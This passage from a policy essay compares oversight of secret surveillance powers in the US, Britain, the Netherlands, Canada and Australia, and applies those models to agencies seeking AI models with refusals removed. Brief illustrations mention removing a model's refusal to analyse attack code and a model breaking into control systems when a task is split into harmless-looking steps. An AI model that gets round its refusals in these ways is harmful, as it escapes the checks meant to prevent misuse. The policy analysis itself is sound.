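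In its first year, 2018–19, the TIB rejected roughly one request in twenty. A temporary law on cyber operations, in force since July 2024, lets ministers appeal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. For some operations, it also moved part of the checking from the board to a second body that supervises during the operation. Supporters argued that hackers change servers faster than the board can approve each new target. The same problem will arise with AI, because a developer may update a model several times during one investigation.

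Canada's Intelligence Commissioner is a retired judge who reviews certain authorisations that ministers give to the country's signals intelligence and security services. The commissioner decides whether the minister's conclusions are reasonable. The minister must hand over the information used to make the decision, including anything officials said aloud, but not cabinet secrets. An authorisation takes effect only when the commissioner approves it in writing. Commissioners have sometimes approved an authorisation but refused some of the activities in it, which is useful when most of a request is sound.

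The Canadian scheme has two gaps that an AI law should avoid. A minister can extend some authorisations by up to a year without going back to the commissioner. Ministers can also authorise the signals agency's offensive cyber operations without the commissioner's approval. These are among the operations where an agency might most want a powerful model with its refusals removed.

### Australia's two assessors

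In Australia, the attorney-general can issue a notice requiring a communications company to build a new capability, if the communications minister agrees. The company must normally get at least 28 days to comment on the proposed notice, and during that time it can demand an assessment. The attorney-general then appoints two assessors, a former judge with at least five years on the bench and a technical expert with a high security clearance.

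The assessors consider whether the notice would create a systemic weakness and must give that question the most weight. They also consider whether the demand is reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible, and whether it is the least intrusive measure that would work. They consult the company and the agency, and they send their report to the company and the attorney-general.

The attorney-general must take the report into account but can issue the notice anyway. In 2020 James Renwick, then the independent reviewer of Australia's security laws, recommended giving the power to approve compulsory notices to a tribunal with technical experts. Of the five schemes, however, only Australia's lets a company start a review of its own case by a judge and an engineer. A body that approves orders for AI will also need both, because a lawyer cannot judge a change to a model by reading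 the order.

### What approval rates show

A high approval rate can misleadingly suggest that a court approves whatever the government requests. In 2025 the U.S. government filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance. The court approved all of them and changed eight of the orders, according to a letter to Congress from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026).

The courts' administrators count draft applications, which reach the court at least a week before the final ones. By their count, which the letter also gives, the court received 257 drafts for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2025. It granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The court therefore approved 100 per cent of final applications for electronic surveillance and granted 61 per cent of drafts unchanged. The rates differ because the government can narrow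 or withdraw a draft when the judge raises questions, and the Justice Department does not count those earlier changes.

The court received three applications for business records in 2025. The courts' administrators list all three as modified, but the Justice Department lists three as approved without modification.

For 2024, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported 352 applications of all kinds, of which 15 were denied in part and none in full. It counted 267 orders granted and 72 modified, three of which were yearly approvals of whole programmes. The 2025 total of 257 covers fewer kinds of application, so comparing the two years does not show whether the court has become stricter.

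None of this proves that the judges were careful. A "modified" order could have lost half its targets or a single clause. An agency that wants 30 days can ask for 60 and let the judge cut the request in half. If every request went this way, the court would have a modification rate of 100 per cent without denying the agency anything it needed. A judge also can't easily catch a false statement if nobody else sees the application, as the errors described in the next section show. But an agency that has learned the court's standards and sends only sound requests will deserve a very high approval rate.

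British commissioners also refuse few warrants outright, and their questions too can lead an agency to change or withdraw its request. The Canadian commissioner handles too few cases for a refusal rate to mean much. AI requests would probably be rare as well. If an approver had a one-in-five chance of refusing each request, independently of the others, there would still be about a 7 per cent chance of twelve approvals in a row.

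Better figures would compare what the agency first asked for with what it got, separately for scope, duration and the removal of restrictions, and would include the requests it withdrew. The approver could also have someone check a random sample of applications against the agency's own files, since only that kind of check can show whether the agency told the approver the truth.

### What Congress did about Section 702 in 2026

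Under Section 702, which Congress added to the 1978 Act in 2008, the court approves rules for a whole programme, rather than a particular target or notice as in the earlier examples. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit the rules, and each approval lasts up to a year. Agencies then choose the targets themselves, who must be foreigners believed to be abroad, and American communications companies must hand over the targets' messages.

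Section 702 had at least 350 times as many targets in 2025 as individual court orders for electronic surveillance. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates that Section 702 had 349,823 targets that year, up from 291,824 in 2024. The individual court orders covered between 500 and 999 people in 2025.

The collected messages also include those from Americans who write to these targets. The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the messages for a particular American. Intelligence officials say a warrant would make the tool less effective, while a bipartisan group of lawmakers says the Constitution requires one. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a report on the site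 anoni.net. Stricter internal rules can evidently reduce searches greatly without requiring a judge's approval, though it is unclear from the totals whether the remaining searches were justified.

The law was due to expire in April 2026. After plans for an 18-month and a five-year renewal collapsed, President Trump signed a stopgap until 30 April (AP, 2026). On 29 April, the House voted 235 to 191 for a renewal until 2029. That bill would have required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans and created prison terms of up to five years for deliberate misuse. It had no chance in the Senate because Republican hardliners had attached a ban on a government digital currency, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Congress passed another short extension instead. On 5 June, the Senate refused, by 47 votes to 52, to take up the longer bill, according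 to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

By June, lawmakers were also fighting over who would run the intelligence agencies. Democrats would not back an extension of Section 702 while Bill Pulte, the head of the housing finance agency, was set to become acting director of national intelligence. Senate majority leader John Thune, a Republican, was also uneasy and told reporters that the country did not need a "weaponized" director, according to McDaniel (2026). On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, and Section 702 lapsed the next day.

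Surveillance continued after the lapse because existing orders remain in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The court had approved another year of collection on 17 March. Companies must still comply and are still protected from lawsuits. When the order expires in March 2027, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, unless Congress acts first. In early June, two senior Republican senators had already asked the administration to prepare, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap.

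In November, Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in July, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted a quick renewal so that companies would not start refusing to cooperate. Supporters hoped to add Section 702 to the annual defence bill, but more than 25 civil society groups objected because that would prevent a separate debate and vote on a warrant. On 18 November it was still undecided whether the bill would include it. The anoni.net report of 4 December gives no later decision.

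The March order is in dispute. The court reportedly objected that the FBI used search filters to reach Americans' messages without the legally required approvals and records, but it still authorised another year of surveillance. The government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary but had done neither by the end of October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Eight days after the ruling, an official fact sheet listed the FBI's compliance on searches of Americans as 98.9 per cent. If the FBI did not count filtering as searching, that figure may have left out the filtering the court objected to.

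Agencies will want programme approval for AI too, because seeking separate permission for every prompt would be impractical. Programme approval might be acceptable for ordinary testing through a company's servers. But an approval that covered "frontier models for cyber defence" would let the agency decide which restrictions to remove and which systems to copy, the decisions that most need an outsider's review. The lapse also shows that a law's expiry date may stop very little if year-long approvals remain valid after it. An AI law should specify that approvals end when the law does, perhaps with a few weeks to wind down access.

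### Safeguards from start to finish

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with programme approval in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. United Kingdom* (2021). Journalists and rights groups brought the case after Edward Snowden disclosed details of British and American surveillance. The court's Grand Chamber accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk for national security, but required "end-to-end safeguards".

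The state must assess at each stage whether its actions are necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the executive, though not necessarily a court, must authorise the operation at the outset, when officials define its aim and scope. The operation must also be supervised while it runs and independently reviewed afterwards.

Britain's old system, which predated the double lock, failed on three counts. A minister approved the warrants without an independent check. The applications did not describe the categories of search terms that analysts would use. And analysts could search with terms linked to a particular person, such as an email address, without first getting internal permission. The court found that the system violated the rights to privacy and free expression.

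The judgment binds Britain and applies in practice to the other members of the Council of Europe, but it has no force in the United States, Canada or Australia. It concerns people's private communications, not a company's model weights, so it would apply most directly when a government uses a model to go through intercepted messages. Its reasoning is still useful when an agency wants to copy a model. An approval that covers only the copying would repeat the British mistake with search terms, because the approver would not know how the agency intended to use the copy.

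### What an application for a model should contain

An American surveillance application must describe the target, the facts that justify the request, the information sought, the privacy rules and the duration. An application for access to an AI model needs different details. In the table's invented example, a cyber defence agency wants help with a malicious program that has appeared in hospital networks.

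| Item | What the agency must state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact model, and where it will run | The version released on 3 March, on the company's servers |
| Purpose | The task, and sworn facts showing why it matters | Find out how one malicious program spreads between hospitals |
| Users | Every person, contractor and partner agency with access | Eight analysts in one unit; no contractors |
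| Restrictions to be removed | Each refusal, filter or contract term, listed separately | The refusal to analyse working attack code; everything else stays |
| Duration | Start, end and maximum use | 14 days and 5,000 requests |
| Less intrusive options | What the agency has tried, and why it was not enough | The ordinary version refused to examine the code |
| Return or deletion | What happens to outputs, copies and any models trained on them | The account closes; an inspector checks that unneeded outputs are gone |

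The version matters because two models with the same name may behave differently. If the agency will receive files, the application should include a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. Under the American law, when a target moves and the order does not name the places in advance, the agency must normally tell the court within ten days of starting surveillance at a new place, and explain why. An agency could have the same duty when the model covered by its order is updated.

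"Less intrusive options" is the item agencies will be most tempted to answer with boilerplate. The approver should ask for the actual requests that the ordinary model refused. The agency should also have to say whether the company's own staff could do the work, or whether a model that anyone can download would be enough. If such a model would be enough, copying a company's secret weights is hard to justify.

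An expert needs to review the list of restrictions. Fine-tuning a model to analyse attack code may also make it more likely to write such code, so the change can have effects that the request doesn't describe. The company should add its own page on side effects, because its engineers know the model best. But the company also has a commercial interest in refusing, so an independent expert like Australia's technical assessor could test its claims.

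The same form works for an order to change or withdraw a model, with a few alterations. The agency would describe the danger and list the milder measures it had considered, such as a new filter or a block on certain customers. Instead of addressing return or deletion, it would state when and how the company may restore the system.

### Emergency access

All four schemes with binding approval let officials act before getting it in an emergency. In the United States, the attorney general can authorise surveillance if there is no time to get an order and the facts would support one. He or she must inform a judge at the time and apply to the court within seven days. The surveillance must stop as soon as the agency has the information it wanted, the judge refuses the application, or the seven days run out.

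In Britain, the judicial commissioner must decide on an urgent warrant by the end of the third working day after the day of issue. Because weekends and public holidays do not count, the period normally ends on Wednesday if a minister issues the warrant on a Friday. If the minister issues it on the Thursday before Easter, the period ends a week after issue, as late as the American limit. The Act has no urgent procedure for technical capability notices, which is sensible because building a new capability rarely takes only hours.

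A Dutch minister can also let a service start at once, but must inform the TIB immediately so that it can review the decision. The Canadian rule is the weakest. A minister can issue an emergency authorisation for the signals agency's operations for up to five days, and the Intelligence Commissioner is notified of it but cannot approve or refuse it.

The consequences of a refusal also vary. In Britain the agency must stop as soon as it can, and the commissioner can order it to destroy what it has collected or limit how it uses the material. The agency's actions before the refusal remain lawful. Dutch law requires the service to destroy the data. Under the American rule, no one may present the information in a trial or other official proceeding, and officials may not use or disclose information about an American without that person's consent. The attorney general can make an exception if the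 information indicates a threat of death or serious injury. The attorney general also assesses compliance with these restrictions, despite having authorised the surveillance.

### After a refusal

These remedies suit recordings and messages, which an agency can delete. To see how they would work for AI, suppose the agency in the hospital case declares an emergency on Monday and gets the model with its refusal removed. On Wednesday the model finds a previously unknown flaw in a widely used email server. On Friday the approver refuses the application because the ordinary version would have been enough. The company closes the account and the agency deletes every output. Eight analysts still know about the flaw, and a colleague in the department that hacks foreign networks would want to know about it.

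A ban on use goes further than deletion here, but it is difficult to enforce. If the agency breaks into a foreign server a year later, it can claim to have found the flaw independently. The approver could bar the eight analysts from related operations for a time, but the agency is already short of experts. It would be better to make the agency report the flaw to the maker of the email server, because knowledge of the flaw is of little use once users have installed the fix. The prospect of losing a possible weapon would also give the agency a reason not to declare emergencies lightly.

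This works only for knowledge that someone can make obsolete. If the analysts have learned a trick that gets past the model's refusals, the developer can try to block it, but the trick may work on other companies' models. If they have learned how to make a dangerous substance, no change to the model can make that knowledge obsolete. The agency may also have used the model's answers to train its own system. An approver can order that system deleted if the access log shows it exists.

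No later order can fully undo these effects, so the limits must apply from the start. Emergency access should normally run through the company's servers, with a log, a cap on the number of requests and no transfer of weights. The approver should learn of the access when it begins, as an American judge does. Software that can work on thousands of tasks at once can do a lot in seven days, so the cap on requests may matter more than the deadline.

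The one serious objection is that the government cannot leave everything on the company's servers if thieves are about to steal the weights or someone inside the company is tampering with them. In that case, officials could move an encrypted copy to a neutral custodian and give the approver one of the two keys needed to decrypt it. The copy would be safe there, and the agency could not run it until the approver agreed.

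## Cleared advocates for a party that cannot see the evidence

An honest, sceptical judge in a one-sided hearing can still get the facts wrong, because nearly everything the judge knows comes from the agency that wants the order. Judges can catch a weakness visible in the application itself. According to ODNI, the office of the US director of national intelligence, the US surveillance court refused in January 2025 to let the FBI use a classified technique because the bureau had not shown that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each place it wanted to monitor. It is much harder for judges to catch a fact that the agency leaves out, which the other side's lawyer would bring up in an ordinary trial.

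### What the FBI left out

The best-documented case is that of Carter Page, who had advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The FBI suspected him of working with Russia and obtained four successive court orders to monitor him. Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, then had his team compare the applications for those orders with the government's own records. The team reviewed more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. Horowitz (2019) told a Senate committee in *DOJ OIG FISA Report* that the first application contained seven significant errors or omissions, and that the total had reached 17 by the last application.

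FBI lawyers had at first thought it a "close call" whether they had enough evidence. Reports from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, persuaded them that they did. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI reason to doubt those reports, but agents did not tell the Justice Department, and none of the three renewal applications mentioned it. All four applications also left out that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013, and that some of what he had told that agency overlapped with the FBI's allegations. Page could have quickly explained this to a lawyer, but nobody could ask him without revealing the surveillance.

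Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that the case agents deceived anyone on purpose, though he considered their explanations inadequate. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email about Page's link to the other agency. Horowitz would not speculate about whether the judges would have refused a complete application. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two orders lacked a sufficient basis.

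To find out whether the Page case was an exception, the inspector general's auditors visited eight FBI field offices and picked 29 applications to monitor or search Americans, all from fiscal years 2015 to 2019. Under the Woods Procedures, which the FBI adopted in 2001 after the court complained about errors in 75 applications, an agent must keep a file with a document to support every factual statement. The FBI could not find the original files for four of the 29 applications. When the auditors compared the other 25 with their files, they found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in every one, with an average of about 20 per application.

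The Justice Department then reviewed the same 29 applications and reported 209 errors to the court, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). The department considered four errors material, meaning they could have influenced the finding of probable cause. In one, the FBI told the court that a target had expressed support for an organisation but did not mention evidence that the target had said so to provoke a reaction from law enforcement. Another 209 statements had no adequate support in the files, although the FBI later found support elsewhere. Files were missing or incomplete for at least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020.

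An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described the mistakes as mostly technical and said that none had affected a decision. But the Justice Department itself judged whether its errors mattered. The auditors did not check whether the applications left out relevant facts, and omissions of that kind were the most serious problem in the Page case. They also did not choose the 29 applications at random, so the error rate they found may not hold for the 3,399 applications of this kind from those years. The audit is weak evidence that judges approved surveillance they should have refused, but much better evidence that they were relying on a checking procedure that agents often had not followed.

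Since 2024, officials have had to certify that an application is accurate and complete, and to include any information they know of that might clear the target. Intentional misconduct before the court leads to suspension without pay or dismissal. These rules work only if the official recognises which facts help the target, and an opposing lawyer has a much stronger incentive to look for those facts.

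Auditors also depend on the agency's records. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion piece on the disputed March ruling, argues that agencies could keep some searches out of audits by not logging them as searches.

### American friends of the court

In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden's disclosures, Congress gave the surveillance court a panel of outside advisers, each known as a friend of the court, or amicus curiae. The presiding judges of the court and its appeals court choose the panel. When an application presents a new or significant question of law, the judge handling it must appoint someone from the panel or find that doing so would not be appropriate. Judges may also appoint an adviser in any other case.

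The judge therefore decides whether to appoint an advocate, and neither the target nor the panel can insist on one. The condition for appointing one also concerns questions of law, not doubtful facts. The Page applications relied on familiar law and incomplete facts, so they would probably not have required an appointment. After Horowitz's report, the court did appoint a panel member, David Kris, but to assess the FBI's proposed reforms.

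The judge also decides which documents the adviser may read. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals, listed the documents in an exhibit to its *Order Appointing Amicus Curiae and Briefing Order* (2016) and gave its clerk five days to hand them over. The order treated the adviser as court staff for security purposes but still required eligibility for access to classified information. When the lower court appointed the lawyer Amy Jeffress in December 2020, it first determined that the listed material was relevant to her task and safe to share, according to the U.S. government's *Notice Concerning the Court's Order of December 14, 2020, Appointing Amicus Curiae* (2020). Page's case shows the weakness of this approach, because a judge cannot list a document without knowing that it exists.

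In 2024 the two courts made seven appointments of five people, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Even if each appointment concerned a different application, advisers saw only 2 per cent of that year's 352. Neither court found that year that an appointment would be inappropriate, so the number was low mainly because the judges thought few cases raised new questions. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021), a study of the first five years, called the record "mixed at best". It identified several declassified cases where the court had appointed nobody even though the legal question seemed obviously new or significant.

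The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* now lists ten panel members, six of them lawyers and four of them technologists from cyber security and digital forensics. The technologists could question a claim about a hacked server, but testing a frontier model is a different skill, and a court dealing with AI would need people who have it.

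In April 2024, Congress allowed the court to appoint several advisers in one case and required it to do so for the yearly Section 702 rules, unless it finds that this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. In 2025, the court used advisers to examine how the government's reading of a new drug-trafficking provision would affect that year's procedures, according to ODNI. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, and the requirement has had no new rules to apply to since then. Congress also required the court to have attorneys review applications for individual surveillance, which could help with weak reasoning but less with missing facts.

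Another change weakened the advisers by requiring them, under the U.S. Code, to keep to the specific issues the court identifies. The Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, objects that one of an adviser's most important jobs is to raise arguments the judges have not thought of. It also expects the new preference for people with experience in both privacy and intelligence collection to favour former officials. That preference is easier to defend than the limit on arguments, since a former official may know which records to ask for. The Brennan Center wants Congress to adopt the Lee-Leahy amendment instead, which passed the Senate by 77 votes to 19 in 2020 but never became law. The amendment would have required advisers in more kinds of sensitive case and given them wider access to documents.

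Appointments to the panel have become political too. Fox News reported that Republican lawmakers called it "insane" that the judges had chosen Jennifer Daskal, who had worked with the Biden administration's short-lived Disinformation Governance Board. *Amendment to H.R. 8035* (Roy, 2026) would have the Senate put forward names before the judges choose. This might make the panel more widely trusted, but could also fill it with people politicians expect to be agreeable.

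### British special advocates and the gist

Britain's special advocates act in the interests of the person whom the court has excluded, unlike a friend of the court, who assists the judge. Parliament created the role in 1997 for deportation cases, after the European Court of Human Rights criticised Britain for giving a man no effective way to contest secret evidence. Parliament later extended the role to other kinds of case.

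The attorney general, who is also the government's chief legal adviser, appoints a barrister with a security clearance as special advocate. The advocate can speak freely to the person and their ordinary lawyers until the government hands over the secret material. After that, the person may still write to the advocate, but the advocate needs the court's permission to reply with anything more than an acknowledgement. The government learns of each request and can object. In the closed hearing, the advocate argues that the government could safely disclose more, questions its witnesses and tries to show that the evidence does not prove the government's case.

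Suppose a secret report puts a man at a meeting in Leeds on 4 May, when he was in hospital in London. The special advocate knows the date but cannot ask the man where he was, and the man, who can prove he was in hospital, does not know that the date matters.

In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects without a criminal trial. All nine judges held that the government must tell a suspect enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. This disclosure is called the gist. The government may keep its sources and the details of its evidence secret if the gist meets that standard, but it may not rely solely or decisively on secret evidence if it gives the suspect only general assertions.

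If the government will not disclose the gist, it cannot rely on the allegation. In AF's case, the home secretary revoked the control order rather than disclose more. One of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, agreed with the result only because he had to follow a recent judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, which he thought was wrong and might destroy the system of control orders. His objection is serious, because the best evidence against a dangerous person may come from an informant whom even a short summary would expose.

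The right to a gist does not extend to every case. In *Tariq* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to an immigration officer who claimed he had lost his security clearance because of discrimination. In 2015 the Court of Appeal applied it to Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank contesting severe financial restrictions. An AI company would probably have a better claim to a gist if the government ordered it to shut down its main product than if it lost a contract.

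Special advocates have complained for years about the ban on communication. They say they rarely ask for permission to speak to the person, partly because the request itself shows the government what they are thinking. They also complain of late disclosure, too few support staff and the difficulty of finding experts who can give evidence in secret. Ministers have replied that the rules already let advocates ask the court, and that even an innocent question could give away a secret. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, examined closed hearings in civil cases in a review published in 2022. He accepted that such hearings had a proper place, and many of his recommendations were practical, including better support for the advocates.

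The government is right that a question can reveal a secret. If an advocate asks about 4 May, the excluded party will guess that the secret evidence concerns that date. But the judge could let the advocate ask about all of April and May, and could decide on the advocate's request to ask the question without showing it to the government's trial team. A security officer from outside that team could check the question first.

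### Yahoo's secret case

The excluded party in a surveillance case usually does not know about the case, but a company that receives an order does. In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that preceded Section 702. It let the government order communications companies to help monitor people abroad without a separate warrant for each person. Yahoo received such orders that autumn and refused to comply, arguing that they violated its users' constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

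The government asked the surveillance court to compel Yahoo to comply. The temporary law expired in February 2008, during the case, but the court held that existing orders remained enforceable, according to a Congressional Research Service account that does not name the company. In April the judge ordered Yahoo to comply. Yahoo appealed and asked to delay compliance until the appeal was decided, but the court refused. The government then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, which would have come to about $26 million in the first four weeks. Yahoo began to comply in May, three months before the appeals court ruled against it.

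The appeals court accepted that a company may argue for its users' rights. For AI, this is the most useful part of the case, since people usually won't know that an agency has fed their data into a model. The court still faulted Yahoo for producing no evidence of actual harm or a serious risk of error. Yahoo could not have produced any, because the government had shown classified procedures to the judges but not to Yahoo's lawyers.

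Yahoo could not tell its users about any of this. The appeals court published a censored version of its ruling in January 2009 that left out the company's name. The name became public in 2013, and most of the documents followed a year later. Marc Zwillinger, the company's lawyer in the case, has been on the court's panel of advisers since 2015.

Companies can still contest such orders even though Section 702 has lapsed, and the court can still hold a company in contempt if it disobeys. A large developer might be able to afford a case like Yahoo's, but a small one could face a fine bigger than its annual revenue before any judge heard its appeal.

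### Who should speak in an AI case

An agency might want to block the release of a model because, in a classified test, the model broke into a copy of a power station's control system. The developer's lawyers are the obvious people to reply, if some of them have clearances. The developer's engineers may know that the agency tested an early version without the filters that customers will get. But the lawyers can use that knowledge only if they are allowed to describe the test to an engineer, so at least one engineer needs a clearance too. Otherwise the developer, like the man who was in hospital on 4 May, may have an answer to the evidence without knowing that it is needed.

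A gist could solve part of the problem if it describes how the attack worked. For example, the agency could say that the model broke into industrial control equipment when a user split the task into harmless-looking steps. Engineers can then reproduce the attack and try to stop it, and the agency doesn't have to name the equipment or the flaw. The developer can do nothing if the agency says only that the model "poses a cyber risk".

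An independent advocate for the public would ask about people whom neither the agency nor the developer represents. A hospital may want to use the new model to find flaws in its own network, which it couldn't do if the agency blocked the release. If the agency wanted to use the model itself, the advocate would ask whose messages it planned to search. A developer might not ask that, especially if the agency was also a customer.

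Neither of these lawyers can tell whether the test was sound. A technical expert would ask how often the model had succeeded, how much help it had received from people, and whether a model that anyone can download could do the same. Three successes in a hundred attempts with hints from an engineer would show much less capability than ninety without help. The expert should also be able to repeat the test, because a written summary may omit a failed run, as the FBI's applications omitted Page's earlier contacts.

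The developer is the party most likely to have mixed motives. A company that earns much of its income from government contracts may decide that resistance would cost too much. One that resists may be protecting its trade secrets or its reputation with customers, and will naturally describe this as protecting the public. For example, when Section 702 was about to expire, some American telephone companies warned that they might stop collecting data for the programme, but they cited their own legal liability, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026). The Brennan Center, which often criticises surveillance, argued that a company would face more legal risk by refusing to comply.

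A self-interested argument can still be correct, so the approver should hear the developer and have someone else check its claims. The expert and the public advocate have conflicts too. Most people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer, or hope to, and a rival's former employee may be too ready to believe that a model is dangerous. The expert should disclose past employers, shares and current job applications. The public advocate has no client who can complain about poor work. It would help to give the advocate a fixed term, a budget that the agency does not control, and a clearance that the government can withdraw only for reasons a judge has accepted.

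Copying a model's weights or blocking its release is serious enough to need a public advocate, an expert and the developer's lawyers. For ordinary testing through the company's servers, a public advocate who can read the file and call in an expert is probably enough.

### Testing whether an advocate is real

A government can appoint a cleared advocate and still leave that person unable to affect the decision. Four conditions make the difference.

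| Condition | An advocate who can affect the decision | An advocate in name only |
|---|---|---|
| Early notice | Gets the draft request when the approver does | Learns of the case after the agency has the weights |
| Full file | Reads everything the approver reads, and can demand the agency's other test results | Reads a selection that the agency has made |
| Technical help | Can have a cleared expert repeat the test | Can only read the agency's summary |
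| Right of appeal | Can take a refusal or an approval to a higher court | Can only put an objection on file |

Early notice is the hardest of these to guarantee in an emergency. An advocate on call could still join within hours, since the approver has to learn of the access when it begins. If even that is too slow, the advocate should get the file the same day and argue at the later hearing, when the approver decides whether the agency may continue.

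Agencies are likely to resist the right to demand other test results the most, arguing that an advocate could use it to search through unrelated operations. The approver can limit the demand to tests of the same model for the same purpose. The agency should also have to certify that it has handed over the results of every such test, including any that contradict its case.

An appeal is of little use if the government can do something irreversible before it is decided. Yahoo had to hand over data while its appeal was pending, and a victory in August would not have restored the privacy of messages already read. A court can let an agency keep querying a model on a company's servers during an appeal, because the court can stop the queries at any time, but it should not let the agency copy the model's weights until the appeal is over.

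## Testing a claim that information must stay secret

When an advocate argues that the government could safely disclose more, the judge has to decide who is right. Officials usually know far more than the judge about the informant, weapon or software flaw involved, but they may also want to hide a mistake. Accepting every secrecy claim would let the agency decide its own case, but a judge who relies on instinct instead may expose an informant. Requiring the agency to answer the same questions in the same order each time reduces both risks.

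### Five steps

The agency starts by naming the exact fact it wants to keep secret, the harm that disclosure would cause, and who would cause it. A judge can test a claim such as "If page 4 becomes public, the group behind the hospital attacks will learn that we read its messages and will switch to another app," but "This file would damage national security" is too vague to check.

The agency then releases everything except page 4. It replaces that page with a summary or an admission that gives the other side most of what it needs, and it sets a date or event that will end the secrecy. Someone outside the agency decides whether it has done all this properly.

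Each step already exists somewhere in American or British law, though no single procedure contains all five.

| Step | Existing rule | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Name the fact, the harm and who would cause it | Under Executive Order 13526, an official who classifies information must be able to describe the damage | The official need not write the description down until someone challenges the decision |
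| Separate what can be released | Under the US Freedom of Information Act, agencies must release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts | The agency makes the first cut, and someone has to know what to request |
| Offer a substitute | Classified Information Procedures Act | Covers only federal criminal cases |
| Set an expiry date | Executive Order 13526 requires a date or event, usually no more than 25 years away | AI models become outdated much sooner |
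| Let an outsider decide | American judges in information and criminal cases; Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Judges often defer to officials on the question of harm |

### The accident report in *Reynolds*

On 6 October 1948, a B-29 bomber caught fire while testing secret electronic equipment and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members. The secretary of the Air Force refused, saying the plane had been on a "highly secret mission". The trial judge ordered the government to show him the papers so that he could check the claim himself. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as proven and awarded damages.

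The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), still the leading case on the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold military secrets from a lawsuit. Under *Reynolds*, the head of the department must personally consider the matter and then formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. The more the other side needs the information, the harder the judge should examine the claim, but no need can outweigh a genuine military secret. If the circumstances alone show the danger, the judge should not insist on reading the documents, even in private. The Supreme Court upheld the Air Force's claim on that basis, although no judge had read the report.

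The justices thought the widows had another way to prove their case. The Air Force had offered to let them question the three survivors about everything except classified matters, and nothing suggested that the secret equipment had caused the fire. The survivors' testimony may not have been an adequate substitute, because a crew member who saw an engine burn may know nothing about how mechanics had maintained it.

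The widows settled for 75 per cent of the original award. In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, learned online that the government had declassified old accident reports, and she ordered the one about her father's crash. More than 250 declassified pages attributed the crash to poor maintenance and training, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Government Lied in Landmark Secrecy Case* (2003). The families returned to the Supreme Court and said the papers held "nothing approaching a 'military secret'", the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. When the Court would not hear them, they sued again in a lower court. The government replied that papers that look trivial today may have been sensitive fifty years earlier, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

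The families lost in *Herring v. United States* (2005). To reopen such an old settlement, they had to prove a deliberate fraud on the court. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the Air Force's claim could be read as covering the workings of the B-29 itself, and that on that reading it was true. The court also pointed out that the report named the electronics squadron and revealed that the project needed a plane that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. It thought judges could hardly work out half a century later which of these details would have interested a Soviet spy.

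The ruling leaves open whether the Air Force honestly feared for its secrets or wanted to hide its negligence. The five steps would have made that question less important. Even if every detail on the Third Circuit's list was sensitive in 1953, an official could have crossed out those details and given the widows the pages on maintenance. According to the Federation of American Scientists, constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argues that the Supreme Court could have had a judge inspect the report privately. Executive Order 13526 now forbids officials from classifying information to conceal errors or prevent embarrassment, but this ban is hard to enforce if no outsider reads the document.

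The privilege can also leave a government contractor without a remedy. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two aircraft makers said the Navy had delayed their work on a stealth plane by not sharing what it knew about the technology. No court could examine that claim without exposing stealth secrets, so the Supreme Court let neither side recover money from the other. If an AI developer accused an agency of using a model beyond the agreed limits, and the proof was in classified logs, the developer's lawsuit could end the same way.

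### Substitutes in criminal trials

In *Reynolds*, the justices recognised that criminal cases differ from civil ones, because a government that prosecutes someone should not withhold evidence the accused needs. Some defendants took advantage of this by threatening to reveal secrets in court unless prosecutors dropped the case, a tactic known as graymail. Congress responded by passing the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980.

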